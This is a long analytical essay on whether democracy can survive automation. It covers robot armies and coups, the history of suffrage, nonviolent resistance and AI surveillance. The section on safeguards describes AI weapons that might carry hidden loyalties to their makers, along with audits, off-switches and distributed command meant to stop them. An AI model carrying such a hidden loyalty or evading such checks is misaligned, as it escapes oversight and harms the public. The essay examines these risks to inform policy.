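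Even without a robot army, a few people might have exclusive access to AI much better than everyone else's. They could use it to plan strategy, find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards, or develop weapons without employing people who might raise the alarm. Forethought thinks employees would find it hard to prevent such access, because executives and heads of state could demand it for the sake of productivity or national security.

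Armies might adopt the technology too slowly for any of this to happen soon. Hadshar accepted that military procurement is often slow in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, but did not find this reassuring. An army that has long avoided AI may have little practice in checking it, and a crisis could then force it to buy quickly. Foreign rivalry therefore lowers the risk by giving human commanders a reason to stay loyal, as McMahon and Slantchev argue, but also raises it by increasing the pressure to replace them before anyone has tested the machines properly.

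Forethought's scenarios are conjectures about systems that did not exist when it published them. Its argument about soldiers has better support, because it follows from what Singh and others have learned about real coups. If officers' expectations of one another protect a democracy, replacing the officers removes that protection. If the protection comes from the ability to discover plots, some of it could survive, but the police would have to detect a plot involving very few people.

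### Commanders, makers and the law

Automation has a mixed effect on c because each member of the elite faces a different risk. A president whose machines obey only him has little to fear from his generals. Business owners who supported him have more to fear than before, because no officer can refuse an order to seize their companies. Forethought adds that a new ruler could replace even the people who had helped him take power.

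A head of government could easily ask for military robots that follow his orders, since he is often the formal commander of the armed forces and the request would sound reasonable. Forethought describes an army that trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first. Leaving that undecided could make the army dangerous even if nobody intended a coup.

If the machines secretly obey the company that made them, the company's head escapes the guardianship dilemma, but the government faces a worse one because it can't tell whether its army is loyal and may need the company's own AI to find out. Rival companies would also be in danger, so they and the government would both have reason to insist on inspections.

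Machines that obeyed the law would be safest for voters. They might make coups harder, because human officers tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, and these machines would not. They would also protect owners from a president who wanted to seize their property.

But somebody has to decide what the law requires. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, describes the legal confusion in the United States when a senior commander defies an apparently lawful presidential order to use force at home in ways that could violate civil liberties. Engineers can't easily train a machine to handle such a case if lawyers can't say what the general should do. Forethought warns that a leader could use AI to write justifications that the machines would accept. Law-abiding machines would also enforce laws passed by a captured legislature, so they would prevent illegal seizures of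 power but not legal ones.

The danger of a coup thus deters an elite from relying on force, and so helps the public, only as long as several people could take control of that force and none of them can be sure of winning. Once one person expects the machines to obey him, he has a reason to attempt a coup. Crowds can't defeat the machines, and he no longer has to accept the voters' decisions. Other members of the elite should want to stop him, but they may recognise the danger too late or hope to share in his success.

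### Safeguards and their weak points

Forethought wants armies to ensure that no single person commands enough machines to stage a coup. Human officers could each control a small group of machines, or large operations could require approval from several officials, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. A would-be dictator would then need other people's cooperation again. But a leader who appoints the officials can choose compliant ones, and every extra approval slows the army down in a war.

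It also recommends that armies buy from several suppliers, so that no one company can build hidden loyalties into every machine. If four companies each supply a quarter of the force, a dishonest one controls only that quarter. But the companies might all use the same AI system to design their products, and any hidden loyalty in that system could spread to all four. A quarter of the force might also be enough to seize power if the rest did nothing, so the other machines would need instructions to resist.

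Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties in AI systems. Forethought wants them to see the training data and code as well as the finished system, and wants security strong enough to stop even a company's most senior executives from tampering. Those executives would have to pay for the restrictions on themselves, and might complain that the restrictions slowed their researchers down. Auditors whose own AI was much weaker than the company's might still miss a hidden loyalty. Forethought opposes merging the leading AI projects into one unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, because there might then be nobody outside the project capable of checking it.

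An off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment could stop machines that had joined a coup. But whoever held the switch could also use it to disarm the state, so the switch itself would need guards.

More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens and that only human soldiers should deal with an insurrection. This would do more than the other proposals to preserve the public's leverage, because the elite would again depend on people who might refuse to shoot. The guardianship dilemma would also remain, since those soldiers would have leverage over the elite. But the state would have to keep a substantial human army after machines had become cheaper and better, and a leader facing a serious revolt would be tempted to break the rule.

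A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might first remove these safeguards, but Forethought replies that he couldn't remove all of them alone. For example, a government needs an AI company's consent to rewrite their contract, though it might press the company hard to agree. Many people who would seize power given an easy opportunity might also never work to create one. Finally, powerful people who don't know which of them would end up in power share an interest in making sure that nobody can seize it. That is a good reason to agree on safeguards early, because someone who already expects to win has much less reason to accept them.

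### Power without a coup

Safeguards against coups would do little to stop an elite that gained control gradually. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar said she was still very concerned about seizures of power but gave more weight than Davidson did to wealth and to people's ability to understand what is happening around them. Qureshi, who interviewed her, writes in his summary that she argues such gradual changes "could be just as dangerous".

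In one future Hadshar describes, Americans still vote, but political parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to help choose their candidates, so the candidates who emerge suit the companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by promising larger payments from the state, and people go along with this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what everyone else believes.

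An elite that ruled this way would largely avoid the guardianship dilemma, because it would not need soldiers to hold the public down and so would give them no special leverage. In the numerical example, it would pay for concessions instead of repression and keep control of the decisions it cared about most. A robot army trained to obey the law would have no reason to intervene, because a party that takes a computer's advice about candidates isn't breaking any law. But Hadshar's scenario requires companies to influence nominations and opinions for years without provoking voters or rival companies into stopping them, and she offers much less evidence for this than historians and political scientists have gathered about coups.

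## Did fear of revolt make past elites share power?

The pessimistic argument holds that elites extended the vote because they feared revolt or needed soldiers, and that they will take it back once machines remove both pressures. This combines a claim about what creates democracy with a claim about what sustains it. Economists have tested the first claim fairly thoroughly for nineteenth-century Europe. The second matters more to people who can already vote, but the evidence on it is much thinner.

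### Revolutions next door

Fear of revolution is hard to measure because the theory concerns revolutions that never happened. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, addressed this problem by looking at revolutions in other countries. Rulers who hear of an uprising nearby learn that they may be in more danger than they thought, and the news encourages their opponents to revolt too.

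"Workers of the World, Unite!" lists 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938. In each, at least two armed camps with substantial public support controlled important parts of a state for a month or more. The main estimates use the 16 largest events and the voting laws of 12 western European countries, and adjust for differences in income, urbanisation, schooling, war and trade. One more revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a major suffrage reform that year. For a country with a 5% chance of reform in an ordinary year, the chance would rise to about 8%.

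The effect weakened with distance, which is what we would expect if rulers found nearby revolts more alarming. Aidt and Jensen estimate that a revolution 500 kilometres away added about 2.4 points to the franchise, while one 1,500 kilometres away added only about 0.5. The order of events in 1848 also fits this explanation. The revolution began in Paris on 22 February, and by 29 March the rulers of Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Belgium had all announced concessions. The Danish king could follow the revolution's spread across central Europe day by day, and he gave way before it reached Copenhagen.

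Aidt and Jensen can't rule out that countries already close to reform happened to be the most exposed to foreign revolutions. They calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the whole result, which they find highly implausible. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the measured differences, such as schooling and urbanisation, explained very little.

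Liberal ideas might also have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. To test this, Aidt and Jensen tracked where 371 liberal writers, politicians and other public figures lived each year, and found that accounting for them made little difference to the results. But when they controlled for everything that affected all of Europe in the same year, the estimated effect of a revolution on the franchise in that year was only weakly significant. They also accept that foreign revolutions may have worked by helping reformers within the elite to bully their opponents. Fear of revolt would still have mattered in that case, but partly because some members of the elite used it against others.

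The study covers only Europe's first wave of democratisation. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also prompted reforms in Africa.

### When fear leads to repression instead

A frightened elite doesn't have to concede anything. In Aidt and Jensen's version of the theory, it prefers extending the vote to using force only if

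σ > (y_A − y_D) / (1 − β).

Here σ is the cost of repression, y_A and y_D are the elite's yearly income under autocracy and under democracy, and β is the value it puts on next year's income relative to this year's. Suppose democracy would cost the elite 2 units a year and β is 0.95. The total loss is then worth 40 units today, so the elite would grant the vote if repression cost 50 units but use force if it cost 10.

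Automation would probably lower σ and, by increasing inequality, raise the other side of the formula. There is some historical evidence for the effect of inequality. Aidt and Jensen found that foreign revolutions did less to extend the vote in countries with more unequal incomes, though they had income data for only some countries. If a country is still a dictatorship when machines take over its policing, fear of revolt therefore seems unlikely to make its rulers accept democracy.

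### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 allows a closer test, because violence was far more common in some parts of the country than in others. In August 1830, landless farm labourers in Kent began a wave of attacks that spread across southern and eastern England. They burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and sent farmers threatening letters signed by a mythical Captain Swing. There were at least 2,818 riots before the unrest ended the following spring.

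Almost all the riots happened between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on reforming Parliament, which the Whigs supported and the Tories opposed. Across England's 244 constituencies, the average share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies rose from 43% in 1830 to 57% in 1831. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) found that each additional riot within ten kilometres of a constituency raised that share by about 0.47 percentage points. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which would account for about 4.5 points of the 14-point gain, or about a third. Aidt and Franck's own estimate is about half.

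The number of riots near a constituency had no such relationship with its results in 1826 or 1830, so the riots don't seem to have been concentrated in places that already favoured the Whigs. The riots had spread by road from the Kent village of Sevenoaks, so as a further check, Aidt and Franck predicted the number of riots near each constituency from its travel time to Sevenoaks. This method gave an effect of about 2.5 points per riot. If that were right, the Whigs would have lost ground in 1831 without the riots, so the smaller estimate is probably safer.

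The labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The Act enlarged the electorate from 2–3% to 4–6% of the English population, mainly by admitting people with more property than the labourers had. Aidt and Franck suggest that the existing voters hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the rural and urban poor. An elite in an automated economy might similarly make concessions to the engineers or officials who could lead a revolt and offer very little to everyone else.

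Before the election, the House of Commons had approved the bill in principle by only one vote, 302 to 301, on 22 March 1831. Aidt and Franck studied this vote in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* and reached a different conclusion than they had in their study of the election. They found that petitions and peaceful meetings influenced members more than fear of violence did. Urban violence had some effect, but rural violence had none. Members also tended to support the bill if their counties would gain seats from it.

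The same riots seem to have influenced voters but not their representatives, perhaps because most members didn't live in their constituencies and had a home in London, far from the riots. Because the majority was a single vote, peaceful agitation, urban violence and self-interest could each have decided the result, so it makes little sense to look for a single cause of the Act.

### A reform that paid for the police

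Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, dispute the assumption that elites choose between sharing power and repressing people. English landowners had long opposed a professional police force because they feared the king would control it. In the 1830s the Whigs gave Parliament control of the Crown's civil spending, weakened the influence of the king and his allies over elections, and let taxpayers elect town councils. With these reforms in place, taxpayers were willing to fund police forces. In 81 towns that set up a force in 1836, policing averaged 23% of town spending the following year.

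On this account, the propertied classes widened the vote partly so that they could build a stronger police force without fearing it. Owners in an automated economy might insist on elected control over robot police for the same reason. But the reformers of the 1830s needed middle-class taxpayers to help pay for the police. Owners who could pay for robot police on their own would have less reason to share that control with anyone else.

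### Votes for soldiers

The main rival to the revolt theory is that rulers gave people the vote because they needed them to fight in wars. A government can conscript soldiers, but it can't easily make them fight hard. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) argues that rulers may have to reward conscripts with the vote, because they could break a promise of payments once peace returns, which is the commitment problem Acemoglu and Robinson describe.

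An elite could also break a wartime promise of the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni argue that it won't if another war is likely soon, because soldiers it has cheated will not fight for it again. In a simplified example, suppose an elite would lose 100 units if defeated and 30 if it shared power. It is better off keeping its promise as long as the chance of another war is above 30%. If that chance later fell to 10%, an elite that had promised only payments would stop making them, but one that had extended the vote would find it much harder to take back, because the soldiers would now share control of the government.

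A constant danger of war makes elites' promises of payments credible, so they don't need to grant the vote. A constant threat of revolt has the same effect in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Both theories can therefore explain why Germany built a welfare state before it became a democracy, so we can't tell from the German case which is right.

Some of Ticchi and Vindigni's other cases fit the war theory poorly. Their examples of reform during or soon after major wars include Denmark and Norway, which adopted universal suffrage in 1915, Sweden in 1918 and the Netherlands in 1919, but all four were neutral in the First World War. Although a neutral country may still want willing soldiers in case of invasion, fear that the Russian Revolution would spread explains Sweden's reform at least as well. Aidt and Jensen's figures give the war theory mixed support. Countries at war extended the vote to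 an additional 3 or 4% of men, but war didn't help predict when major reforms would happen.

*The Martial Origins of Democracy*, by Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, offers a broader test by examining conscription around the world since the Napoleonic Wars. They found that conscription made countries more likely to extend the vote to more men, but found no link with other aspects of democratisation and no sign that conscript armies protect elected governments from coups.

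### What happened when mass armies ended

The age of mass armies was quite short. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) traces its beginning to the railway. Earlier armies had to find much of their food wherever they marched, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways could supply armies of that size, which let governments mobilise a tenth of their population or more.

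In data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, armies grew sharply after 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war. Armies shrank after about 1970, as missiles became accurate enough to strike from a distance. The evidence that missiles caused the decline is weaker than the evidence that railways caused the growth, because governments may have bought missiles after deciding they wanted smaller armies.

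The end of mass armies offers a rough test of whether democracy can survive without them. Britain and the United States gave up conscription decades ago, and France, Italy and Spain followed after the Cold War. All five still elect their governments. If rulers' need for mass armies had been keeping democracy in place, at least some of these countries should have lost it by now.

But robots would replace people more fully than missiles did. Soldiers in a smaller, professional army can still refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The five countries also still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers. Their experience shows that democracy can survive without mass armies, but surviving without human soldiers or workers would be much harder.

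### Democracies that rulers did not choose

These theories all assume that rulers decided to share power. The political scientist Daniel Treisman examined democratisations since 1800 in *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) and concluded that deliberate choice could explain at most a third of them. In about two-thirds, rulers made mistakes while trying to keep power. Some called elections or started wars and then lost them. Others began limited reforms and lost control of them, chose a successor who secretly favoured democracy, or ignored popular unrest until it overthrew them.

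Treisman's finding counts against the idea that elites usually share power out of fear, but it doesn't show that revolt was unimportant. A ruler who ignores a crowd loses power only if the crowd can remove him. If he had machines that could disperse the crowd, he could ignore it safely. The machines might also let him stay in power after losing an election he had expected to win. They would be less help to a ruler who had lost a war, since the enemy might have destroyed them.

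In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found that conflict between elites and the public over the distribution of wealth played a part in just over half of the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000, but drove fewer than a third of the reversals. Democracies therefore don't usually fail because elites want to escape redistribution, though none of the countries studied had an economy that could run without its people.

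### What keeps democracy in place

von Knebel separates the rise of democracy from its survival, and doubts that elites' fear of removal was the main cause of its rise. He points out that countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar al-Qaddafi.

Gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat of revolt, however, because it leaves out mass disobedience and the chance that soldiers will change sides. Von Knebel also concentrates on transitions that rulers led or assisted, rather than those closer to revolutions. Aidt and Jensen measured the threat more directly, and their evidence is better for Europe before 1938.

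Von Knebel explains the survival of democracies by their performance. They have tended to win their wars and use information better, and he cites an estimate that countries become about 20% richer per person after democratising. He expects automation to weaken these advantages. Robot soldiers don't need to believe in their cause, and AI might let a central government process the volume of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. He also thinks elites may stop supporting democracy as inequality makes redistribution more expensive for them.

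Good performance helps to explain why democracies prosper and win wars, but not why an elite would leave a democracy alone. Suppose national income is 120 under democracy, with 30% going to the elite, and 100 under dictatorship, with 60% going to the elite. The elite gets 36 under democracy and 60 under dictatorship, so it would gain from ending democracy even though the country would become poorer.

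Some concessions that elites made in fear lasted well after the immediate danger had passed. By Aidt and Jensen's list, seven of the 12 western European countries never cut back the franchise between 1820 and 1938. Britain, one of the seven, extended the vote again in 1867, 1884 and 1918, long after the Swing riots had ended. When Aidt and Jensen left out reforms that countries had reversed within ten years, foreign revolutions still had a clear, though smaller, effect on reform.

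Fear of revolt can also help to end a democracy. Spain had revolutionary outbreaks in 1933 and 1934, and its franchise collapsed in 1936. In Germany, universal suffrage followed the revolution of 1918 and lasted until 1933, when many conservatives helped Hitler into power partly because they feared communism. The public's ability to revolt didn't save its right to vote in either country, and it may have made some of the elite more willing to support a dictatorship.

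The vote can outlast the pressure that won it, partly because it helps people to organise. Aidt and Leon-Ablan, in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, found that places that gained representation in 1832 sent more petitions afterwards, partly because their civic organisations had become stronger. Losing representation had the opposite effect. People who keep the vote may therefore become better at defending it, while a partial loss could make further losses harder to resist.

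Research that von Knebel cites supports the concern about partial losses. Economic development makes a democracy less likely to start moving towards autocracy, but doesn't protect it once the decline has begun. Only about a fifth of the democracies that began to decline avoided a complete breakdown. If that pattern holds, the wealth that AI creates might make a first attack on democratic institutions less likely, but voters couldn't count on it to stop the decline after such an attack.

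Past democracies also lost elites' reasons to share power one at a time. British elites stopped worrying about the Swing rioters, but they still needed workers and soldiers, many of whom later gained votes, unions and parties of their own. When armies shrank after 1970, employers still needed workers. Full automation could end the need for both workers and soldiers within a few decades. Voters would then have to rely on institutions and organisations they had built while elites still needed them.

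## Can crowds still prevail against armed forces?

If the institutions that voters rely on failed, people could still protest in the streets. They could win without defeating an army if the government, though still armed, lost the cooperation of people it needed. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) recounts how security forces in Serbia ignored orders to shoot at demonstrators in 2000, and how unions and professional associations in Sudan stopped cooperating with Omar al-Bashir in 2019. Al-Bashir fell, although many observers had thought his rule unshakeable.

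### How often revolts succeed

The best-known figures come from Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which compiled 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nearly all of them aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The article counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its aim within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result. By that measure, 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. In Chenoweth's larger collection, which runs to 2019 and includes 565 campaigns that had ended, the rates are almost the same, at 51% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones.

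Chenoweth's explanation is that unarmed movements attract more people from more parts of society, which gives them more ways to win over the government's supporters. Violence against them also tends to backfire, because it can bring more people onto the streets and make soldiers question their orders, whereas soldiers under attack from armed rebels usually stay united. Among campaigns that met a violent crackdown, Stephan and Chenoweth found that nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed as violent ones. Large-scale defection by soldiers or police more than quadrupled the chance of success.

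But campaigns could succeed without large-scale defections from the security forces, which occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. In some of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded without them, civilian officials may have abandoned the government instead, as they did in much of Eastern Europe in 1989. In South Africa, many white business owners publicly supported the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions.

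Even against a robot army, a popular movement could still use strikes, boycotts and officials' refusal to cooperate. But full automation would weaken strikes and refusals by officials, because both work only when people's labor is needed. Boycotts would work only as long as companies needed ordinary customers.

Peaceful protest doesn't reliably make soldiers defect. When Stephan and Chenoweth tested for this, they found no significant effect. In *Disaggregating Defection* (2025), Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates think this is partly because researchers had lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. They found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the government and withdraw their support from it. Desertion and changing sides were more likely during violent campaigns. Peaceful protesters may therefore owe much of their success to soldiers who do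 their jobs badly, which takes less courage than joining a rebellion. Replacing soldiers with machines would end this mild disloyalty, even if rebels occasionally captured or hacked some of the machines.

Governments can also make defection rarer without robots, by dividing their security forces into separate organisations with specialised tasks. In research summarised by Peace Science Digest, the likelihood of defection in an average country was 76% when the forces were minimally specialised and 14% when they were moderately specialised. Soldiers in some dictatorships may therefore already be unlikely to defect, and those governments would gain less from robots than one with a single conscript army.

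### A dispute over the data

Crabtree and Holbein (2026) dispute the claim that peaceful revolts do better than armed ones. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, they reanalysed Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the book that grew out of the 2008 article. They conclude that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured its argument, and that other results don't hold up under modest changes to the statistical models. They see no clear basis in comparisons between countries for believing that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, but add that this isn't evidence that nonviolence backfires.

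Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables for the book in April 2026. In August they followed with a working paper, which is listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page. Its title describes the evidence for nonviolent resistance as "surprisingly strong".

An older worry is that the data leave out failed nonviolent campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged in 2008 that they couldn't include nonviolent movements that governments had crushed in their infancy. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, calls this a streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his lost keys under the lamp because he can see better there. To bring the nonviolent success rate down from 51% to 26%, researchers would need to have missed about 96 failed nonviolent campaigns for every 100 they recorded, without missing any failed violent ones. That is a lot, but the police in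 an efficient dictatorship may break up many groups before anyone outside the country hears of them.

Both methods have often worked, which the critics don't deny, and that matters more to whether crowds can still win than which method works better. Failures missing from the data are a bigger problem, especially when the figures are used to judge the future. If governments became very good at stopping movements early, fewer failures would be visible enough to count, and the recorded success rate could even rise while the public was losing power.

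### Why revolts have failed more often since 2010

The recorded success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen. According to Chenoweth, it stayed above 40% from the 1960s until about 2010 and reached 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010 it has been below 34%, and only 8% of violent campaigns have succeeded.

The number of victories may not have fallen with the success rate. Ninety-six nonviolent campaigns began in the 2010s, up from the previous record of 60 in the 2000s. If a third of the 96 succeed, that makes 32 victories, slightly more than the 30 that 60 campaigns would produce at a success rate of one half. Social media may have made it easier to start campaigns, including some with little chance of winning, and that alone would lower the average success rate.

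Some explanations for the decline concern governments. The regimes that remain, such as those in Belarus, Iran and Russia, may be unusually tough. They may also have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. Or the United States may have become less willing to press other governments to spare protesters. Chenoweth accepts that governments may have become better at anticipating protest, but finds little historical support for the other two explanations. Observers often call a regime immovable until it falls, and the United States installed or supported many dictators during the Cold War.

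Chenoweth mostly blames the movements themselves. Peak participation in nonviolent campaigns averaged 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Organisers could use social media to gather a crowd within days, but they often lacked an organisation that could plan, negotiate or keep up a general strike. More than half of the campaigns had a violent fringe, up from about a third in earlier decades, and this gave governments an excuse for repression.

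In an earlier interview, Nicholasen's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth emphasised "smart repression" instead. In 2011, for example, someone in Sudan's security services allegedly created a Facebook page for a fake uprising. About 17,000 people said they would attend. Security forces arrested some of those who came and tortured some of these detainees for their passwords, which led to more arrests.

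The two accounts are compatible. If planning online exposes the planners, movements will tend to have fewer leaders and plan less, and a researcher comparing campaigns may see only that movements have become weaker.

Greater brutality explains less of the recent decline in nonviolent campaigns' success than one might expect. A Peace Science Digest summary of Chenoweth's work reports that governments used some lethal violence against 92% of nonviolent campaigns after 2007, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006, but that mass killings of nonviolent protesters had become less frequent. Governments seem to have learned to suppress protest more effectively while killing fewer people.

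Many activists hope that numbers alone will be enough. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes how activists drew a "golden rule" from Chenoweth's research: authoritarian governments almost always yield once 3.5% of the population joins a movement at its peak. In a country of 50 million people, that would be 1.75 million, while the average for recent movements would be only 650,000. The rule summarises past cases, and Chenoweth published "cautionary updates" to it in 2020. It would be a particularly poor guide to an automated economy, where the government might not need the work of anyone in the crowd.

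### Bangladesh, Nepal and Iran

Three recent uprisings ended very differently, and the armed forces had a great deal to do with it.

Students in Bangladesh began protesting in July 2024 against a system that reserved government jobs for certain groups. Security forces and government supporters killed hundreds of people, but the protests kept growing. In early August the army's commanders decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India.

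Young people in Nepal protested in September 2025 against corruption and a ban on social media. The police killed 19 people on the first day. On the second, protesters set fire to government buildings and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army restored order but did not return Oli to office, and it negotiated with the protesters over an interim government.

In Iran, protests over the collapse of the currency spread across the country around the start of 2026 and turned into an attempt to bring down the government. Security forces killed thousands of people in January, and the government survived.

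All three governments had forces that were willing to kill. In Bangladesh and Nepal, the early killings brought out larger crowds, and after the police failed to suppress the protests, the army declined to do so. In Iran, enough of the forces kept shooting to clear the streets. Iran also keeps the Revolutionary Guards and the Basij militia separate from the regular army, a division that makes defection less likely. But three cases are too few to establish that this division explains the different outcome. Iran's rulers also shut down the internet, and many of their commanders probably expected to lose everything if the government fell.

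Repression thus seems most likely to backfire when a government kills enough people to enrage the public but can't or won't kill enough to frighten it off the streets. Soldiers sometimes force a government to stop between those points by refusing orders to kill more people. Machines that never refused an order would let other governments kill on the scale that Iran's did, even if their soldiers would refuse.

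### What surveillance does to protest

A government that finds the organisers early may not have to shoot at anyone. The most careful evidence that AI helps with this comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China. The researchers collected 9,267 episodes of political unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts and found about 28,000 between public security agencies, such as local police departments, and facial-recognition AI companies.

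Local governments in China responded to unrest by buying more of the technology. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Local governments also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because the places with the most unrest bought the most of it, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used thunder, rain and poor visibility, which help to determine whether unrest elsewhere in China also breaks out in a particular place. They predicted each prefecture's unrest from the weather, then checked whether good protest weather increased unrest less where the police already had more AI.

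An increase of one standard deviation in the police's past purchases of AI cut the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of AI and camera purchases cut it by half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools. The reduction therefore seems to come from the police's ability to recognise people, and not simply from richer or better-run places being calmer.

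The evidence has limits. In some versions of the main analysis, the result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept. Although the weather was random, places didn't buy AI at random, so those that bought more may have differed in some way that the checks missed. MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* notes that the researchers couldn't directly estimate the technology's effect on unrest. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott threats, although the results were similar for each type.

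A reduction in local unrest also does not show that facial recognition could stop a revolution. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras, and the government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance may be better at stopping small protests before they grow into a movement than at stopping a movement that has already spread across the country.

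It also hinders the preparation that Chenoweth thinks recent movements have lacked. Suppose organisers need two years to build a movement that can sustain a general strike. If the police have a 3% chance of discovering them each month, they have about a 48% chance of finishing undetected. If better surveillance raises the monthly risk to 10%, their chance falls to about 8%. If organisers reacted by calling street protests at short notice, they would have the kind of movement that has done badly since 2010.

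Other governments will be able to buy these tools. Beraja and colleagues found that after winning a security contract in a part of China with recent unrest, companies produced about 49% more software over two years and became three times as likely to start exporting. China's spending on repression therefore helped pay for products that other governments could use.

### How many people armed machines still need

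Facial recognition has reduced the need for police officers, but people still have to review the results and make arrests. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and that desk officers made up a larger share of the new recruits.

Armed machines still need many people. In Ukraine, drones have made the front so dangerous that many Ukrainian brigades keep very few infantry there, according to the report by Michael Kofman quoted in *The future of war is the future of society*. But casualties have shifted towards drone operators and supply troops. Both sides jam drones' radio links, so some pilots use long fibre-optic cables instead, and many have to work within enemy range. Most Ukrainian units also have ground robots, but these take more skill and training to use than drones.

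Smith expects autonomous drones, which would solve the jamming problem because they choose their own routes and targets and so need no link to a pilot. For now, Ukraine's experience suggests that armies replace riflemen well before they replace technicians.

The police have used armed robots far less. In the best-known case, officers in Dallas killed a gunman in 2016 with a robot carrying explosives, which they steered and detonated themselves. Controlling a crowd is also harder than hitting a vehicle or a trench, because a machine has to distinguish a threat from a frightened person. A government that wants people to go home peacefully doesn't want the machine to treat everyone as a target.

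However, a ruler doesn't need fully autonomous weapons to escape the problem of defection. Suppose a government has 100,000 soldiers and police, of whom only one in twenty would fire on a peaceful crowd. Those 5,000 couldn't hold every city with rifles. But if each could supervise twenty armed machines, they would have as many guns in the streets as the whole force did before. The ruler would still have to identify the 5,000 who would obey, and surveillance of the army could help.

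Each remaining operator would have more power than an infantryman, because operators would be harder to replace. But they might also find it easier to obey, because someone watching a crowd on a screen in another city may be less likely to recognise a neighbour than a soldier in the square would be.

### Whether cheap weapons help rebels

Technology also gives weapons to the government's opponents. A drone that can destroy a tank costs far less than the tank, and a few people can fly one without first winning over a large part of the population. Ukraine has used long-range drones to damage oil facilities deep inside Russia. A commenter under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, also cites the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that critics had expected to collapse within weeks. The commenter thinks even a "ragtag band of insurgents" could make the Strait of Hormuz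 too dangerous for shipping.

This commenter thinks quality of life will depend on who dominates the battlefield. If young engineers with cheap drones do, countries will need to inspire a large class of capable people to fight for them. If executives with multibillion-dollar AI models do, countries will organise themselves around a few hundred powerful people and their engineers, and closely watch everyone else.

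The examples only weakly support the idea that armies are losing ground to their own people. Ukraine is a state with an army, and the Houthis govern territory and receive weapons from Iran. Neither is much like a crowd or an underground group in a country whose government controls the factories and the ports. Smith writes that China has mastered every part of the drone supply chain and may be the only country to have done so. One reader replies that Ukraine now makes about 4 million combat drones a year and depends less and less on Chinese parts, but few rebels could build an industry like that in secret.

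Defences against drones are also improving. Armies already use fast-firing guns, and engineers are developing lasers that would make each shot very cheap. A government could afford more drones and better protection than its opponents. Small groups might do better with cyberattacks, since an automated army depends on software and a single serious flaw would make it vulnerable. But a successful attack would show the government which flaw to repair.

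Being able to hurt a government also doesn't mean being able to replace it. In Chenoweth's figures, armed revolts have become less successful since the 1970s, even though weapons were widely available, partly because the superpowers stopped arming rebels after the Cold War. Syria shows that armed revolt can still work. Its government answered peaceful protests in 2011 with military force and later chemical weapons, and armed rebels overthrew it in December 2024. But that took more than thirteen years of civil war, with foreign powers on both sides, and produced a government chosen by the rebels.

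Drones could even make it harder for peaceful movements to win. If a small group uses them to attack police stations while a large crowd marches, the government can call the whole movement terrorist. Frightened soldiers are also less likely to change their minds about the movement, so the crowd may lose its best chance of getting them to defect. On balance, cheap weapons seem likely to help determined minorities more than the general public. An elite might have to pay such a minority to stop its attacks, but it would have no particular reason to pay anyone else.

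### Can robots hold territory without consent?

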